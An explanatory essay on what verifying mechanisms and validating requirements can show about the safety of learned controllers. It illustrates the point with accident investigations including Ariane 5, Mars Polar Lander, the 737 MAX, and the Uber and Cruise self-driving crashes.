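# What verifying a mechanism can and cannot show about the safety of a learned controller

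## What does it mean to verify a learned controller, and to validate it?

A controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, is the part of a system that reads measurements and chooses actions. For most of the history of control engineering, engineers worked out the rule for choosing actions themselves and built it into the controller, first with mechanical governors, then with analogue circuits and later with software. In a learned controller, the rule comes from training. Engineers supply examples or a score to maximise, and an optimisation procedure searches for a rule that fits the examples or achieves a high score. The neural network that steers a self-driving car is a learned controller, and so is a language model that operates a computer on someone's behalf.

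When a controller can hurt people, somebody has to give reasons to believe that it won't, or that it will very rarely. Engineers have powerful tools for parts of this job. They can prove theorems about a network's outputs, verify a small program that overrides the network in an emergency, or have a chip sign a record of the software it loaded. They can also run the system and watch what happens. How well any of this supports the claim that, say, a car is safe to put on the road depends on which things the engineers compared. Systems engineering calls the two main kinds of comparison verification and validation.

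### A car that brakes for obstacles

A car might have a radar in its nose and a computer that can apply the brakes. Ten times a second, the radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. A short program divides the distance by the speed to get the time left until a collision if nothing changes. If that time is below two seconds, the program applies the brakes fully. At 20 metres and 15 metres per second, the time left is 1.3 seconds, so the car brakes.

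The program is the controller. The car, with its brakes, its tyres and the physics of the road, is what control engineers call the plant. Together they form a closed loop, in which braking slows the car, the slower car changes the next radar reading, and that reading determines the next command. Mistakes affect later readings too. If the command comes one reading late, the car is a metre and a half closer to the obstacle when it starts to brake. Showing that the controller commands full braking below two seconds therefore doesn't show that the car stops short of the obstacle, which depends on the whole loop. That also requires knowing the car's stopping distance.

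A neural network could replace the division. It multiplies the same two numbers by stored constants, called weights, adds up the products, and typically sets any negative sums to zero. It repeats these steps on the results through several layers until it outputs a single number, the brake command. The weights start out random, so the commands are useless at first. Engineers then train the network on, say, a million recorded situations for which they know the right command. The training procedure measures the network's error and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, until the error is small.

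Training produces a file of numbers. A reviewer can find the line in the hand-written program that sets the two-second threshold, but the network has no such line. It may brake at two seconds over most of its range and at 1.7 seconds in a narrow band of speeds that the recordings hardly covered, and nobody will find that out by reading the weights. Because an engineer can't fix the fault by editing a line, the usual remedy is to add examples and train again, which can shift every weight and may change the behaviour somewhere else.

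*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a duty called innocuity, which requires engineers to show that any part of an implementation that doesn't derive from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. The paper gives the example of a software library that a project installs whole because it needs a few trigonometric functions. In hand-written software, the duty covers leftover code like the rest of that library. No single weight in a network derives from a requirement, so for a learned controller the duty seems to cover every weight.

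### Verification and validation

In the best-known statement of the difference, to verify is to ask "am I building the product right?" and to validate is to ask "am I building the right product?" The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits this statement to software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 paper *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*.

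NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's current rulebook for systems engineering, includes nearly the same questions with its official definitions. Verification of a product is "proof of compliance with requirements/specifications". Validation is proof that the product "accomplishes the intended purpose", which NASA ties to stakeholders' expectations and to an early description of how they will use the product. NASA also has engineers validate the requirements before any product exists, by asking whether they will build the right product.

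Some older definitions of validation are narrower. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of course slides, quotes the formal definitions from Boehm's 1984 paper, under which validation means checking the finished software against the software requirements. A team could do this correctly even if the requirements were wrong. When a company reports that it has "validated" a controller, it helps to know which definition it is using, because NASA's is more demanding and is the one that bears on safety.

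NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* allows test, analysis, inspection and demonstration for both verification and validation, so it's a mistake to equate verification with proof and validation with testing. An engineer who feeds the braking network a reading of 1.5 seconds on a workbench and looks for full braking is verifying by test. A carmaker that lends the car to ordinary drivers for a winter is validating, and may learn that they switch the system off because it brakes for manhole covers, which no written requirement mentioned. According to NASA's *Product Verification*, engineers and technicians generally run verification tests in a controlled environment, while validation tests put the product under realistic conditions to see whether typical users can work with it.

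Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, give probably the most useful version of the distinction for learned controllers. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a design and a program. Validation compares a description, or a running system, with what people actually need. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, because two descriptions can be so precise that nobody can dispute whether they agree. Needs are not that precise, so validation "necessarily involves human judgment", as Pezzè and Young put it, and people may misunderstand one another or disagree.

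Products sometimes pass verification and then fail validation. NASA's *Product Validation* describes this case and lists extensive rework, compromises with the customer and sometimes cancellation among the results. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes a well-structured, modular real-time system that could not run in real time on its users' workload, a problem that an early study of the workload would have revealed. Boehm considers writing a correct program for an arbitrary specification only part of an engineer's job. The UC Irvine slides contain a smaller example, apparently by accident. One sample requirement is that train doors shall open when the train is stopped, and the criterion for passing is that the doors open once ground speed equals zero, so a controller that opens the doors of a train halted in a tunnel would pass.

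### From a human need to a running device

Between what people want and what a machine does lies a chain of five things. For the braking car they might be:

1. A need: people don't want to hit things, and they don't want a car that brakes for nothing.
2. A system requirement: the car shall not strike a stationary obstacle in its lane at any speed up to 60 km/h.
3. A component specification: whenever the reported distance divided by the reported closing speed is below two seconds, the controller shall command full braking within a tenth of a second.
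4. An implementation: the source code, or the weights together with the program that evaluates them.
5. A running device: the processor in one particular car, with whatever file it has actually loaded.

A specification is the written statement of what a component must do, and under which assumptions. It can look much like a requirement, and NASA's rulebook treats it as one, but the two differ in what they may mention. Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* defines a requirement as a desired relationship among things in the machine's environment, whereas a specification may mention only the parts of that environment that the machine can sense or control. The braking controller's specification can therefore mention radar readings but not obstacles, which the controller has no direct access to.

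Assumptions fill the gap. An assumption is a statement about the world that engineers rely on and that the component can't make true by itself: the radar is accurate to half a metre, the brakes respond within a fifth of a second, the tyres grip. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, calls such statements domain properties and breaks verification into two implications:

- program + computer ⇒ specification
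- specification + assumptions ⇒ requirement

Bloomfield and Rushby have similar checks, which they call correctness and intent. In Easterbrook's scheme, validation means asking whether the engineers have discovered and understood all the relevant requirements and domain properties. Neither implication helps answer that question, since both start from a list somebody has already written.

Easterbrook illustrates this with a door lock that opens when someone types a valid password. The requirement is to keep unauthorised people out, and the software can meet its specification while the requirement fails, because people share passwords. The lock depends on the assumption that people keep their passwords secret, so the same program might work well in an office and fail entirely in a care home whose residents can't remember their passwords and tell them to each other. This is why a system needs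 a stated operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work (the car industry calls this the operational design domain). For a car, these include the kinds of road, the weather and the range of speeds. The assumptions are supposed to hold within the operating domain, but someone still has to make sure that the car stays inside it.

The component specification is the hardest part to supply for a trained network. Engineers can write one for the network that reads a distance and a speed, as above, but not for a network that reads camera images. There the requirement concerns pedestrians, the shared phenomena are the brightness values of a few million pixels, and nobody has a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The training examples stand in for the missing specification, but they define the required behavior only for the cases they contain.

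This problem is worse for a language model that operates a computer. Its measurements are text and screenshots, its actions are commands, and its plant is the computer and everything reachable from it, including other people. "Don't delete anything the user would miss" is a reasonable requirement, but nobody knows how to restate it as a condition on text and commands. A narrower rule, such as "never run a delete command outside this folder", is easy to check. Pezzè and Young discuss how engineers check a simple property in place of a difficult one, but in their account the simple property has to imply the difficult one. The folder rule doesn't imply the original requirement, because the user may well miss a file deleted from inside the folder.

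### Which check tests which link

The table shows how the main kinds of check relate to the chain. A safety monitor is a separate, usually simple component that overrides the learned controller when the system is about to cross a limit. Attestation is a statement, signed with a key held in hardware, about which software or model a device has loaded. Behavioural evaluation means running the system in chosen or real situations and recording what it does.

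| Check | What engineers compare | For the braking car | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network | Implementation with specification | For all readings in a stated range, the output below two seconds is full braking | Whether the readings are right, and whether two seconds is enough |
| Verification of a safety monitor | The monitor's program with the monitor's specification | Below 1.6 seconds the monitor brakes, whatever the network commands | Whether that limit leaves room to stop |
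| Attestation | Running device with implementation | The chip signs a fingerprint of the weights file it loaded | Whether those weights are any good |
| Behavioural evaluation | Running device with requirement or need | Testers approach 500 obstacles and count collisions | Every approach that nobody tried |
| Validation of requirements | Requirements and assumptions with need | Reviewers ask what else the car must not do, such as brake hard under a motorway bridge | Whatever the reviewers don't think of |

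Behavioural evaluation can test the whole chain at once, even where nobody has been able to specify a component, but it usually can't cover every possible input. Pezzè and Young give the example of a trivial function that adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years (the chapter prints 30,000, an arithmetic error). A grey-scale image of only ten by ten pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has 2^800 possible values.

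Pezzè and Young call testing optimistic because a faulty program may pass. Many automated analyses are pessimistic: they may reject a correct program or return "don't know". A failed proof attempt is therefore weak evidence against a network, unless the tool also produces a concrete input on which the network misbehaves.

The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, accepts both testing and static analysis as ways to verify learned components. Testers must use data that was not used in training, since a network can score well on examples it has in effect memorised. The guidance calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario in the defined operating environment. That is a demanding standard, though it depends largely on how the scenarios and environment are defined.

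### Mechanism-level verification

Proofs about a network, verified monitors and attestation are all forms of mechanism-level verification. In each case, engineers check that one identifiable part (the weights, a program, a monitor, a chip) has a stated property. The result is always that the property holds if the assumptions hold.

The condition limits how much the result can be worth. Suppose engineers have a flawless proof that the braking network commands full braking in time whenever the radar is accurate to half a metre. Suppose also that the radar is off by more than that on one approach in a thousand. The proof then caps the rate of late commands at one in a thousand, because

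P(property fails) ≤ P(assumptions fail).

The true rate may be far lower, since a bad reading often does no harm, but the proof can't show that. A more rigorous proof of the same statement wouldn't lower the cap, but a better radar or a proof that covers larger errors would. All of this concerns only the brake command. Showing that the car stops in time requires a further step, with further assumptions.

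Boehm warned in 1979 that formal verification gives "considerably less than a full guarantee" of a correct program. Part of the evidence was that researchers had found errors in published proofs. Proofs that a computer checks step by step have largely removed that worry, but their conclusions still hold only if their assumptions do.

There is disagreement about how much verifying the mechanism can show about the learned part. Bloomfield and Rushby think that strong assurance requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, and that this is currently infeasible for machine learning, where developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment. They would rather surround the network with conventionally engineered guards and verify those, although they concede that a guard that has to recognise other cars will itself need learned perception. One reply is that a solver can prove a bound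 on a small network's output without anyone knowing what a given weight is for. That seems right, but such a proof helps only with properties that somebody has managed to write down, and it doesn't show how the network behaves where the proof's assumptions fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying and stating a system's assumptions about its environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of systems engineering. They are writing about conventional systems, which have no learned parts.

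## Why have aircraft and spacecraft been lost when their software met its specification?

Aircraft and spacecraft accidents are a good test of that judgment because official investigators reconstruct what the machine did and sometimes what its makers had checked beforehand. None of the controllers in the six cases below had learned parts. Engineers had written every rule by hand, and other engineers could read it. Even so, in every case except Mars Climate Orbiter, the software did more or less what its specification called for, and this contributed to the loss.

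### Old assumptions in new surroundings

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The trouble started in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer relies on these measurements when it swivels the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two identical systems, one as a backup, with practically the same software as on the older Ariane 4.

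According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's two inertial reference units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. Software in each was converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format that can't hold anything above 32,767, and the number was too large. The specification required a unit that detected any such error to report a failure, store the details and stop its processor, and both units did. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket veered so sharply that the air tore it apart.

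The oversized number came from a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no use in flight. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the developers kept it to keep the software consistent with Ariane 4's. The number depends on horizontal velocity, which builds up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4.

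Engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error, found seven variables at risk, and protected four of them in the code. To help keep the processor's workload under 80%, they left the other three unprotected, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that later overflowed, this was true on Ariane 4. Their reasoning amounted to a small proof that assumed Ariane 4's trajectory, and Ariane 5 flew a different one. Comparing the unit with its specification was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification.

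The inertial reference unit had passed its own tests, which were rigorous and went beyond the environmental conditions expected on Ariane 5. Engineers also simulated many complete flights in closed loop, but used software models in place of the real units they had originally planned to include. They dropped that plan in 1992, partly because they considered the units fully qualified, and so used a verification result as a reason to skip a validation test. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that engineers could have exposed the fault on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for the predicted flight.

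The backup didn't help because it had the same design as the primary, and a design error affects both as soon as they get the same input. The board traced this to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, which rarely affect two units at once.

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace lost its lunar lander Hakuto-R in a similar way. The lander kept a running estimate of its altitude and corrected it with readings from an altitude sensor. Engineers had added a filter that rejected any reading too far from the estimate, to keep a faulty sensor from corrupting it. On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres and the measured altitude jumped. The reading was correct, but the filter rejected it and the sensor's later readings. According to ispace's analysis, published a month later,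 the lander slowed down as planned, but its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about five kilometres up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of propellant and fell.

ispace had run many landing simulations, but it had changed the landing site after the critical design review in early 2021, and the simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain along the new route. Simulating an approach over the actual crater rim would probably have revealed the problem. The filter did what its designers had intended, so ispace's statement that the software did not perform as expected is fair only as a description of the landing's outcome. As with Ariane 5, a decision elsewhere in the project had invalidated an assumption in a component that nobody had changed.

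### Working out whether the vehicle has landed

Software must infer from sensors and switches in the landing gear whether a vehicle is on the ground. The rules engineers have written for this have sometimes been too loose and sometimes too strict.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor that gave a signal when the leg touched the surface. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, since otherwise the lander might tip over. However, the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. In the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a panel appointed by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) followed the probable failure through the code:

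1. Every 10 milliseconds, the software read each sensor. Two positive readings in a row set a marker for that leg to "true", meaning that it had touched down.
2. The legs unfolded. In ground tests, the false signal had lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings in a row.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was giving a positive reading, so that it could ignore one that was stuck. The false signals had died away by then, so all the sensors counted as healthy.
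4. The software now had permission to stop the engines. It found a marker still set to "true" and stopped them.

The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Its software lacked one line of code to reset the marker to "false" in each cycle. Engineers on the next lander project, planned for 2001, had added that line.

Whether the Mars Polar Lander software met its specification depends on which document one means. The JPL Special Review Board notes that the flight software was supposed to protect against premature touchdown signals, so in that sense it failed. But the requirement didn't describe the signals that occur when the legs unfold, and the software designers didn't properly account for them. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) adds that neither the software requirements specification nor any of the test plans called for a check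 of immunity to brief signals. The system requirement was not fully carried over into the component specification, so a proof that the code satisfied the software requirements would probably have succeeded.

Unfolding the legs with the sensors correctly connected to the flight software would have revealed the error. According to NASA, the team corrected the wiring after a leg-deployment test and didn't repeat the full test. There was another chance to catch the error after Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in September 1999, when JPL had more than 50 senior experts draw up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could go wrong. They included a premature touchdown signal, but had no concerns about it after Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software. The experts had accepted an account of how the software worked that turned out to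 be wrong.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The JPL Special Review Board therefore couldn't rule out other causes, although it had little doubt about this one.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing two people. The software's rule for detecting the ground was too strict for that landing. An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift) and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Fully raised spoilers or open reversers could bring down an aircraft in flight, so the software blocked them until it detected ground contact. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft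 in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each of the two main landing gears or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both sides. The reversers needed the load on both gears. The crew could not override either condition.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots, and the crew leaned the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The extra speed left so much lift on the wings that the left gear took another nine seconds to compress far enough for the spoilers and reversers to start working, 1,525 metres along the runway. The wheel brakes started about four seconds later because they depended on the wheels turning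 fast enough, and the tyres were probably sliding on a film of water.

The logic made no allowance for a fast, light, one-sided touchdown on a wet runway. A simulation of such a landing would have shown the delay. The body of the commission's report doesn't describe how Airbus had checked the logic, so it is hard to know whether anyone had run one. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and said the design had affected their actions. It also recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override.

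The commission's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the logic mattered. The aircraft was moving at about 87 metres per second when the right gear touched, and it later slowed by an average of 2.1 metres per second each second. At that rate, it would have needed about 1,800 metres to stop from the first touch, and it had about 2,000. This suggests that immediate braking could have kept it on the runway, but the margin is small, and the estimate assumes that the aircraft would have slowed just as quickly at the higher speed.

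The computer scientist Ladkin, who had suggested soon after the crash that the requirements might be at fault, reports a less critical view from Clive Leyman, a chief engineer who had worked on the A320's landing gear (Ladkin 1996). Leyman's analysis suggests that the lift at those speeds made it impossible to compress the switches in the landing gear, and that the aircraft would probably have overrun the runway even without sliding on the water. Leyman also argued that designers can't practically make an aircraft tolerate every departure from its limits. That seems right, and a looser rule would have made it easier for the reversers to open in the air. How far a requirement should cover crews who exceed the limits is a matter of judgment.

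### An assumption about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved MCAS, a software function that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle during manual flight. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. In both crashes that sensor read far too high (by about 21 degrees in the Indonesian case), and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

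Given its input, MCAS did what Boeing had specified. Boeing's safety assessment had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. The company judged that crews could cope because it assumed they would quickly recognise the movement of the tail, counter it with the trim switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. The pilots' response was an assumption, like the tyres' grip in the braking-car example.

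Boeing had also tested the assumption in simulator sessions, moving the tail as MCAS would and checking how pilots responded. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these sessions had left out the sensor fault that would trigger MCAS. A false angle reading also makes the control column shake, as a stall warning, and brings up alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews in the accidents had to find the cause amid several alarms. A better test would have fed the false reading into a full simulator without telling the pilots what was coming.

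One part of the 737 MAX did break its specification. Boeing had intended every aircraft to warn the crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software it delivered gave the warning only on aircraft with an optional display. Ordinary verification can catch an error like that, but it couldn't have caught the decision to let MCAS depend on one sensor, because that decision was part of the design the software had to implement.

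### The error that verification could have caught

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, when it entered the Martian atmosphere lower than planned. Its thrusters had given it small pushes on the way to Mars. Ground software calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which navigators used to work out the spacecraft's course. An interface specification required metric units, but the file held imperial ones, which differ by a factor of 4.45, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the thrusters.

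In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Leveson relays the developers' explanation. They had adapted software from an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor. Its thruster equation included the factor for converting imperial units to metric, but nothing drew attention to it. The new spacecraft had thrusters of a different size and needed a new equation. The manufacturer supplied one in imperial units, and the programmers put it in without the conversion factor.

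In this case the program did not match its specification, even though the project ran a formal acceptance test. The testers compared the program's output with hand-calculated values that contained the same error. Apparently nobody compared either with the interface specification. Checking a single value against the required units would have revealed the error. The case shows that verification can fail even when the specification is right, because the program and the values used to test it can share a mistake.

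Within about a week of the files coming into use, the navigators noticed that the data looked wrong, but they raised their concerns only informally. Leveson mentions an article by the space journalist James Oberg that differs from the official account. Oberg claimed that JPL had never specified the units. If he is right, the orbiter belongs with the other five cases.

### Is "bad requirements" just a verdict of hindsight?

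The 2004 study covers five losses: Ariane 5, the two Mars spacecraft, a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999, and the solar observatory SOHO, which controllers lost contact with for four months in 1998. Leveson concludes that in all of them, except perhaps the Titan, the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong.

The details of the study support a weaker claim. The software for Mars Climate Orbiter broke its interface specification, by the developers' account. In the Titan case, an engineer entered a wrong constant, and the independent verifiers checked default values instead of the flight constants. At SOHO, someone on the operations team changed a command procedure and left out a command that switched a software function back on, not knowing it was needed. That could be called a requirements error or a coding error. Only Ariane 5 and,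 depending on which document counts as the specification, Mars Polar Lander remain as cases where the software met its specification. The study's broader point that no computer simply wore out or broke in any of the five cases holds up better. The software did the wrong thing, usually in combination with other parts of the system, so more reliable computers wouldn't have helped.

Leveson also goes too far in writing that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. The Ariane 4 flights were surely decent evidence about the ways the two rockets were alike. The problem was that the project hadn't listed their differences.

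A 1993 study by Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist, provides some of the statistical support. It examined 387 software errors in the Voyager and Galileo space probes, which engineers had found during integration and system testing, when they put the parts together. Leveson reports that the errors that could endanger the spacecraft arose most often from differences between the documented requirements and the ones the system really needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system. This evidence has the advantage of not starting from a disaster, but it probably has its own bias. Earlier checks on the separate parts would have removed many simple coding mistakes, which raises the share of requirements errors among those left.

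In *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, Johnson and Holloway argue that researchers and investigators blame requirements far too readily. They say people reason backwards from the accident, assuming that the engineers would have dealt with the problem if they had known about it, so someone must have failed to capture the requirements. This reasoning can be applied to almost any accident. They also show how much the statistics depend on the choice of categories. One analysis of more than 1,000 bug reports, with nine top-level categories, attributed 24% to requirements, while an earlier analysis of more than 16,000 reports, with several dozen categories, attributed 8%.

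The main example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in one engine after taking off from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The engine's electronic controller had two redundant channels, and it cut off the fuel because both had failed. In one channel, some bits had flipped in an unused part of the memory. This looks like a requirements problem, since the programmers had apparently made a wrong assumption about the conditions in which the software would run. In the other channel, solder joints had cracked, probably from repeated heating and cooling. Less than three weeks later, the aircraft's other engine lost power, and investigators found cracked joints in both channels of that controller. Fixing only the software would not have prevented the solder failures.

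The two researchers concede that they examined only one incident in detail, and they don't deny that requirements matter. Their objection is strong against any estimate of the percentage of accidents "caused by requirements", and against the claim that better requirements work would have prevented a particular crash. It is weaker against the claim that a component can satisfy its specification and still contribute to a loss. To establish that, investigators need the specification and a record of what the component did. The Ariane 5 investigators had the specification, and they obtained the record by recovering the two units near the launch site and reading out their memories.

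Hindsight is also a problem for the tests named above. Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to find a test that would have caught the error, and hard to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. It may be fairer to ask how close the engineers came to running it. The Ariane engineers had planned to include the real units in the simulation. The Mars Polar Lander team had tested the legs but did not repeat the full test after correcting the wiring. ispace had simulated the landing without adequate terrain, and Boeing had put pilots in a simulator without the alarms. In all four cases, the test that would have revealed the error differed only modestly from one the engineers had run or planned. There is no comparable evidence for Warsaw, so the hindsight objection is strongest there.

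Better records would help settle such disputes. Leveson found that several investigations implicated the software but never looked closely at how its developers had made the error. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, add that there is no consensus on what software-intensive systems should record for investigators, so after some accidents nobody can reconstruct the state of the software. They also observe that respected experts disagree about how much confidence to place in a system because it meets a given standard; some would say "none at all" and others "beyond a reasonable doubt".

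Even perfect accident records couldn't show how often a verified component has a bad specification, because investigators rarely study systems that work. The more coding errors verification removes before launch, the larger the share of requirements errors among the remaining failures. Johnson and Holloway quote folklore that puts this share above 90% for safety-critical systems. Even if that figure were true, verification could still be very good at removing coding errors.

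## What have investigations of self-driving cars found about requirements?

Unlike those aircraft and spacecraft, a self-driving car combines written rules with trained parts, typically neural networks that turn camera, radar and laser readings into a list of nearby objects and predict where each one will go. When the car does something dangerous, the requirement may be at fault, in which case the car would have done the same with perfect perception. A trained part may instead have made a mistake. Or the rule and the trained part may be dangerous only in combination, usually because whoever wrote the rule assumed that the trained part would make fewer or different mistakes.

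One way to tell whether the requirements or the network caused an accident is to ask which repair alone would have prevented it. Often more than one would have, so blaming only the requirements or only the network can be somewhat arbitrary.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added sensors and its own driving software. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted the woman. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

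| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
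| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to travel along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, and it treated any object it couldn't identify as stationary. The sensors kept detecting the woman as she walked across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, each either stationary or about to move along the next lane.

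The unstable classification was a perception error, while discarding the object's earlier positions was a design decision. Each would have done much less harm without the other, and their interaction was probably the most important technical fault in the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

The software also lacked a requirement to account for jaywalking. It never assigned the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people jaywalk, since it trained the employees in its test cars to watch for jaywalkers, and they told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The omission may not have been decisive by itself, because the software could still predict a crossing from the measured velocity of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The NTSB gives different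 explanations for why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. In one passage, it blames the lack of a crosswalk and of any provision for jaywalking, and in another, the general difficulty of identifying objects. If the first explanation is right, the missing requirement also contributed to the perception error.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Its rules defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the employee could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still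 prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, as its design required, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Some arithmetic suggests that the wrong predictions did more harm than the delay. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 20 metres per second and had 74 metres left, so 2.7 metres per second squared would have been enough. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left and needed more than 8. By then the limit on how quickly braking could increase also mattered, because the software would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. Even if the car had started braking immediately, as hard as its limits allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the higher limit on increasing the braking that Uber adopted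 after the crash, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and partly because the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

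NTSB gave the probable cause as the employee's failure to watch the road and the system. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and rarely checking what its employees did in the cars. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Uber's emergency rule relied on such a person, much as Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots. Research that NTSB reviewed suggests that people monitor automation less well the more rarely it fails. If so, the assumption that a person will notice and respond in time becomes weaker as the learned parts improve.

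Before the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. In each car, an employee was supposed to take over when the software was about to fail. The trips therefore tested the car and the employee together, and provided much less evidence about how the software would behave alone.

Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The newer version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the faults in this crash, but weaker evidence about other crossings, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

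### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

The second movement was a planned response to a collision. In its recall report the following month, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and so made the car pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which reviewed the technical evidence for Cruise, found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's side cameras after the impact. The software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them.

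Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. The perception errors were serious, and correcting either of them might have kept the car still. But the rule also made a dangerous action depend on the software's assessment just after an impact, when someone might be too close to the car for its sensors to detect properly. A requirement to stay still after any contact with a pedestrian, until somebody had checked around and under the car, would not have depended on which side of the car the software registered as hit. It would also have left more cars blocking the road after trivial contacts.

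Exponent compared the Cruise car with a human driver and concluded that an attentive driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. The car had no equivalent step between stopping and pulling over.

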